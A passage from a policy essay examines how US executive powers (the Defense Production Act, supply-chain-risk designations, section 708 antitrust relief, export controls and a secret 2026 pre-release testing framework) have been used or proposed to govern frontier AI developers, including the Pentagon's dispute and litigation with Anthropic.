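The Pentagon threatened to use the Act for the opposite purpose, to get fewer restrictions on a model. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

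On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). If the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

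Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, analyzed the threat the next day. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. He assumed that Hegseth meant Title I and called this an enormous escalation from the 2023 reporting duty. A company that answers questions under section 705 keeps control of its product, but a Title I order may require it to do work it has refused. He argued that the strength of the government's case depended on exactly what it demanded.

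The government could most easily defend a demand for priority access to the version of Claude that other customers already buy. It regularly uses the priorities power this way, including for software, and nobody disputed it.

The Pentagon probably wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its service and that it sold no unrestricted version to anyone. If Claude without them was a new product, the Act does not clearly let the government order it, because it is unclear whether the Act can make a company supply something it does not make. By default, Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, though the department can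 direct otherwise in both cases. Rozenshtein thought neither side had a sure argument, but that the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favored the government. The district court later found that the restrictions on the Pentagon's version were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and that finding would also have helped the government.

The most extreme demand would be for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, although the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compared this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge rejected because Congress had chosen not to grant such a power. The government's position would be stronger under the DPA, which expressly allows some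 compulsion. But Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what values to train into a model, a question courts have not settled.

Biden's 2023 order made it harder for a company to argue that the Act did not apply to AI at all. But it did not help the government show that any particular demand under Title I was lawful, because the order used a different part of the Act to require much less. The precedent was also politically awkward because Republicans had called the order's reporting requirement overreach.

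The threat could be useful even if Hegseth lost these arguments. The Act provides criminal penalties for companies that disobey, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and go to court immediately if it received an order. The penalties also give a company a strong reason to settle early. Anthropic refused anyway on February 26, and Hegseth chose the other option.

### The supply-chain designation

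On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk and no military contractor could do business with it. His department completed the paperwork on March 3, relying on two statutes. The legal challenges went to different courts because Congress requires companies to bring cases under one of the statutes directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

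The California district court temporarily blocked the measures challenged there in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the designation under the other statute, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The D.C. Circuit then ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

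| Point | District court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Evidence of risk | Anthropic cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it | Restrictions built into Claude had already stopped some government tasks |
| Free speech | Officials punished Anthropic for criticizing them | Officials acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
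| Procedure | The department skipped steps that the law required | The department gave prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the government |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the conflict. An American company in a contract dispute fits the description of "any person" who might interfere with a system more easily than that of "an adversary" planning sabotage. But the courts also read the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit wrote that Claude's restrictions had blocked government tasks more than once. The district court discussed an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

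The district court gave a much longer account of how officials reached their decision. Department rules required a risk assessment from the official in charge of intelligence. Instead, Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On March 4, after the designation had been signed, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The court also cited the DPA threat as evidence against the government's case for the designation, which relied on a different authority, because the threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

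In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) replied for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in the appeal. He argued that the district court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which the district court agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on matters unrelated to defense. The court found that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose that ban. Even the government's lawyers did not defend a ban that wide, and told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, according to *ICYMI*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website.

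Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Anthropic can still sell to those contractors for other purposes. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, refusing a term that the department considers essential can help justify excluding a company as a security risk, so companies cannot refuse procurement conditions as freely as is usually assumed. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warned that this leaves contractors less certain of their position.

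Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive.

### Antitrust relief for safety talks

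Section 708 bears on AI companies' 2026 request for a broad exemption from antitrust law. They asked Congress and federal regulators for it so that they could coordinate a slowdown of AI development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Competitors who agree to hold back their products normally risk prosecution and private lawsuits. The administration called the request "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to keep rivals out. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

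Much of what the companies wanted may already be possible. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI suggested that developers could use section 708 to share information about dangerous capabilities, run joint safety research and adopt common standards. It thought they might also agree to pause or pace the growth of their training runs. A company that carried out an approved agreement would have a defense against any civil or criminal antitrust suit, but it could still be sued and would have to show that the defense applied.

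Under Section 708, the President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparedness for it. He can delegate the talks only to Senate-confirmed officials, who need the Attorney General's permission before they consult the companies. Before an agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must consult the FTC chair and find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The section itself does not expire, whereas Congress had extended Title I only through September 2026.

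The Trump administration was already using this procedure for weapons. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that Trump signed a memo on June 11 invoking the Act to address bottlenecks in munitions production. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, wanted to describe supply problems to manufacturers and let them work out solutions together. He said this would allow them to "essentially collude" without breaking antitrust law. He had been pushing for the arrangement for nine months.

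Munitions are an easier case than AI because Cadenazzi's suppliers would cooperate to produce more, the Act's traditional purpose, while AI companies that agreed on a slowdown would produce less. The objection that the Act concerns production and not restriction was weak against a reporting duty but is stronger against a slowdown agreement. The government would have to explain how slower development of American AI helps the national defense, and the Attorney General would have to rule out less restrictive alternatives such as shared testing. An agreement would also bind only the companies that joined, so a developer that stayed out could gain ground on the others.

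Shared testing and exchanges of safety information may not need section 708 at all. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that AI companies have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts questioned in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which agencies can issue without Congress. A coordinated slowdown is legally riskier, and companies that wanted section 708 to protect one would need approval from an administration that has already dismissed their request. Asking Congress for an exemption instead would not remove that obstacle, because the President could veto the bill.

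## Whether measures built on existing law last, and who holds them to account

The most familiar objection to acting without Congress is that a later President can undo the work, as President Trump did when he revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Critics also object that courts may strike such measures down, that the statutes behind them can expire, and that officials can use them without explaining themselves to anyone.

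### Reversal

Revoking an executive order cancels the President's instructions but leaves in place whatever agencies have already completed. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed a second order directing agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The reporting duty for developers was easy to drop because it still had no final rule, and BIS abandoned the proposal, according to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for much more powerful AI.

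Trump had campaigned on repealing the whole order, and the cost of the reporting duty does not explain why it ended. Winter and Bullock estimate that the duty would have required about five companies to send BIS one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the content and frequency of the reports, but none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea during the comment period.

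The Commerce Department's testing of models continued after Biden's executive order on AI ended, and CAISI now runs it. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on agencies' own use of AI, but kept the chief AI officers and extra safeguards for high-impact uses. The part of the order that compelled companies to act ended, leaving measures that depended on civil servants and companies' willingness to take part. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fill some of the gap by making developers publish their safety policies, but Winter and Bullock think states generally lack the capacity to handle the more sensitive details a federal agency could collect.

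In his 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kalil said that policies made by regulation are more fragile because regulation can also reverse them. He recommended asking what would happen the day after everyone affiliated with the current administration left. One remedy is to leave behind civil servants who believe in the work and will continue it unless someone explicitly tells them to stop. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began under Clinton, lasted through three changes of President this way. But support among civil servants could not prevent a reversal on climate policy when the first Trump administration told agencies to change course.

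Kalil's other remedy is to put the policy in a statute. He said that if the power to award prizes had come from an executive order instead, a new President who disliked prizes could have repealed it. Kalil also asked whether a policy needs to last, since the government sometimes has a role for only five or ten years. A temporary AI measure that covers the months before a statute takes effect doesn't need to outlast the administration that issued it.

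Measures that are easy to reverse are also easy to correct, which helps when technology changes quickly. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying base model. An agency could have updated the threshold much faster than the legislature could pass a new bill. But this supports a statute with definitions that an agency can revise, and gives little support to doing without a statute.

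### Lawsuits

Three Supreme Court decisions have made it riskier to apply old statutes to AI. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected an EPA plan to shift electricity generation away from coal under a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act. It relied on the major questions doctrine, which Mehra later raised against Biden's order. Under that doctrine, an agency claiming a power of that size needs more than a plausible reading of vague words. The justices were more suspicious because the EPA had found the power in an old provision and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program.

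Advocates of executive action cite Congress's failure to pass AI bills as a reason to use existing powers. But a company challenging an AI licensing scheme could cite the same bills, starting with Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 licensing proposal, as evidence that Congress had considered such a power and not granted it.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. If Congress has expressly left a decision to an official's discretion, judges mainly check that the official stayed within the limits of that discretion.

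That exception helps the government under section 705 of the DPA, where Congress gave the President discretion to decide what information the Act requires. *Loper Bright* weakens the government's position more when a claim depends on the meaning of a word, such as the claim that retraining a model is one of the "services" the President can allocate under Title I.

The third decision concerned IEEPA, which Trump had used to impose tariffs on imports from most countries. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in February 2026, six justices held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, because the others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The President can still block or restrict foreign transactions. The identity checks that BIS proposed for foreign cloud customers are close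 to that core power, so they look fairly safe. A fee on foreign use of American models would look much more like a tariff and would probably fail.

The legal risk grows with the size of the demand. Asking five companies for a few reports a year hardly raises a major question, while a presidential power to decide which models Americans may use almost certainly does. Purchasing conditions are usually safer, but several federal appeals courts refused to let President Biden use the Procurement Act to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

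If companies can't get a court ruling in time, the government can achieve its aim even with an unlawful order. The 2023 reporting duty lasted almost fifteen months without a ruling, and Commerce lifted its license requirement for Anthropic's models before any court had decided whether the requirement was lawful. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so a company challenging one would have to argue that it violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded Commerce's powers. Supporters of executive action can reply that legal risk has seldom stopped it, but this is a poor defense of the measures when companies can't get timely rulings.

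### Expiry

The Defense Production Act (DPA) has had an expiry date since 1950, and Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Most of the Act's powers expired on September 30, 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's alert to contractors. The lapse continued into November. Congress then renewed the Act for short periods, first until January 30, 2026, and then, in December 2025, until September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

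A stopgap spending bill kept the Act from lapsing again that September. The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiration date to December 11. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and that it became law on September 2. The government was still using the Act in October, when Trump announced up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

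Federal funding also runs out at the December 11 deadline. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress had not passed another stopgap by the end of November, though senators expected one lasting until February or March. Congress could include a further extension of the DPA in that stopgap, as it did with the last extension.

Even short lapses matter for AI because section 705, the legal basis for the 2023 reporting duty, expires along with Title I. If Trump had kept the duty, it would still have lost that basis for several weeks in the fall of 2025. But the Act seems unlikely to end permanently. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for it since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027.

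Congress is more likely to narrow the Act than to abandon it, although it had not done so by early December. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would renew the expiring powers until 2031 but let the President use the priorities power only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

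The bill would make it somewhat harder for the government to give orders to frontier AI companies and slightly easier to get information from them. The Pentagon would need a declared emergency to make a threat like the one it made against Anthropic, though a President can declare a national emergency without asking Congress. The bill would keep the government's power to demand information and raise the maximum fine for refusing from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also create a subcommittee to study how AI and other emerging technologies affect activities essential to national defense.

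An expiry date usefully makes Congress look at how Presidents have used a power. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. Each new use may help a President in the short run, but it also gives Congress another reason to tighten the law.

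### The 2026 testing framework

Trump's AI order of June 2, 2026, led to the main dispute about accountability. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the President gave agencies 60 days to design a classified process for identifying "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models qualify. Agencies also had to create a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developers and the government choose together.

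The administration's position rests on Section 3(c) of the order, which states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump reportedly withdrew an earlier draft in May because he feared it would hold American companies back against China, and the final version cut the access period from 90 days to 30. But Arnold & Porter noted that the order did not mention any consequences for companies that decline to take part.

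Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a licensing system emerged anyway. Ten days after the order, Commerce imposed its license requirement on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it.

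This is good evidence that at least one leading developer waited for government approval, but weaker evidence that the framework is compulsory. Commerce acted against Anthropic under export law, before the framework existed, and OpenAI described a request that it accepted. Conner plausibly infers that OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, but no public record shows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused.

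The framework's text was still unpublished on October 13, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether a participating developer may share its model with foreign governments. A licensing law would normally give applicants published criteria and a way to appeal. Without these, a developer can't tell whether officials are treating it like its competitors. Conner imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding its Democratic counterpart. He has no evidence that this has happened, but under a secret framework the public might not find out if it did.

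The Center for American Progress's alarm in 2026 is mostly consistent with its call in 2024 for agencies to make much wider use of their existing powers. The 2024 survey matched its recommendations to particular statutes and agencies, and also called for new legislation. Conner accepts that the government may need to act against a dangerous model, and even that its action over Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the President a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

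Conner's case depends partly on who is President. He cites the Trump administration's record of punishing opponents as a reason not to trust it with this power, and describes Biden's rules as small by comparison. But the Biden administration also started its reporting requirement without publishing the details. Anyone who asks agencies to read old statutes broadly should expect a President they distrust to inherit the same readings. Conner's proposed safeguards address this problem because they would apply whichever authority a President used.

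### Existing law as a bridge

The best reply to all four objections is that existing powers are meant as a stopgap. They let the government start work while Congress deliberates, and trying to use them shows what a new law must add. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined federal legislation for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His outline is a useful test of this reply, and the table compares its main proposals with the powers already available.

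| Proposal | What current law could support | What needs Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments | Demands for existing assessments under section 705; contract terms for federal suppliers | A duty on every developer to carry out assessments |
| Outside testing | CAISI's agreements and the 2026 framework, if the developer consents | Tests of a developer that refuses |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Agreements and contract terms | Access to every laboratory |
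| Government power to block risky training | Possibly a Title I order, at high legal risk | A clear power, with criteria and a right of appeal |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Voluntary commitments, perhaps with antitrust protection under section 708 | A wait that binds every developer |

Current law could support a version of the first three proposals now, at least for companies that cooperate or want government contracts. CAISI already runs a testing program, so Congress would not have to create one and could concentrate on companies that refuse to take part. But no existing program comes close to blocking training.

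The proposed wait also shows why officials need to compare a measure's details with its purpose. Amodei is concerned about developers using a new model to build its successor, which they can do without releasing it. The 2026 framework resembles a shorter version of his wait, giving the government up to 30 days with a model before its release to other partners. However, a company could comply fully with the framework and still use the model for its own research from the first day.

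A temporary measure is more useful to Congress if officials publish it. BIS abandoned its 2024 reporting rule, but legislators can still read the draft and the comments from companies it would have covered, which show what those companies accepted and what they wanted changed. The 2026 framework may have produced much more experience with frontier models, but the administration keeps the text secret, so members of Congress can't easily copy or correct it. Several senators have had to write to the administration for basic information about the framework.

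Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, would put most of the early effort into the government's capacity to act. Their strategy, "radical optionality", avoids heavy regulation for now while building the expertise, sources of information and flexible legal powers that a government would need if serious risks appeared. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody can predict its capabilities well, and that competent institutions take years to build. Given those assumptions, they think even a small chance of improving the outcome would justify spending almost unlimited public money on preparation.

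Agencies can recruit specialists, test models with the developer's consent and improve how they share information without a new law, but other measures need one. Winter and Bullock support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that would protect employees who tell the government about serious dangers, even when their company has broken no law. They point out that a company could probably have released a model with the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview without warning and without breaking any law.

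The April 2026 essay warned that an unprepared government may regulate clumsily, and later events support that warning. In June, Commerce resorted to export law, which did not fit the danger it suspected. Better testing capacity might have settled the dispute over the seriousness of Fable's weakness before Commerce acted, but Commerce would still have lacked a more suitable power.

More capacity also gives more power to whoever controls it. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that agencies are generally less democratically accountable than legislatures, and suggest limiting the powers Congress delegates and keeping agencies responsive to Congress and the White House. Critics in the 2026 dispute are complaining about the White House itself, so its supervision would not reassure them. Congress would have to provide the oversight, and it could start by requiring the administration to publish the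 framework.
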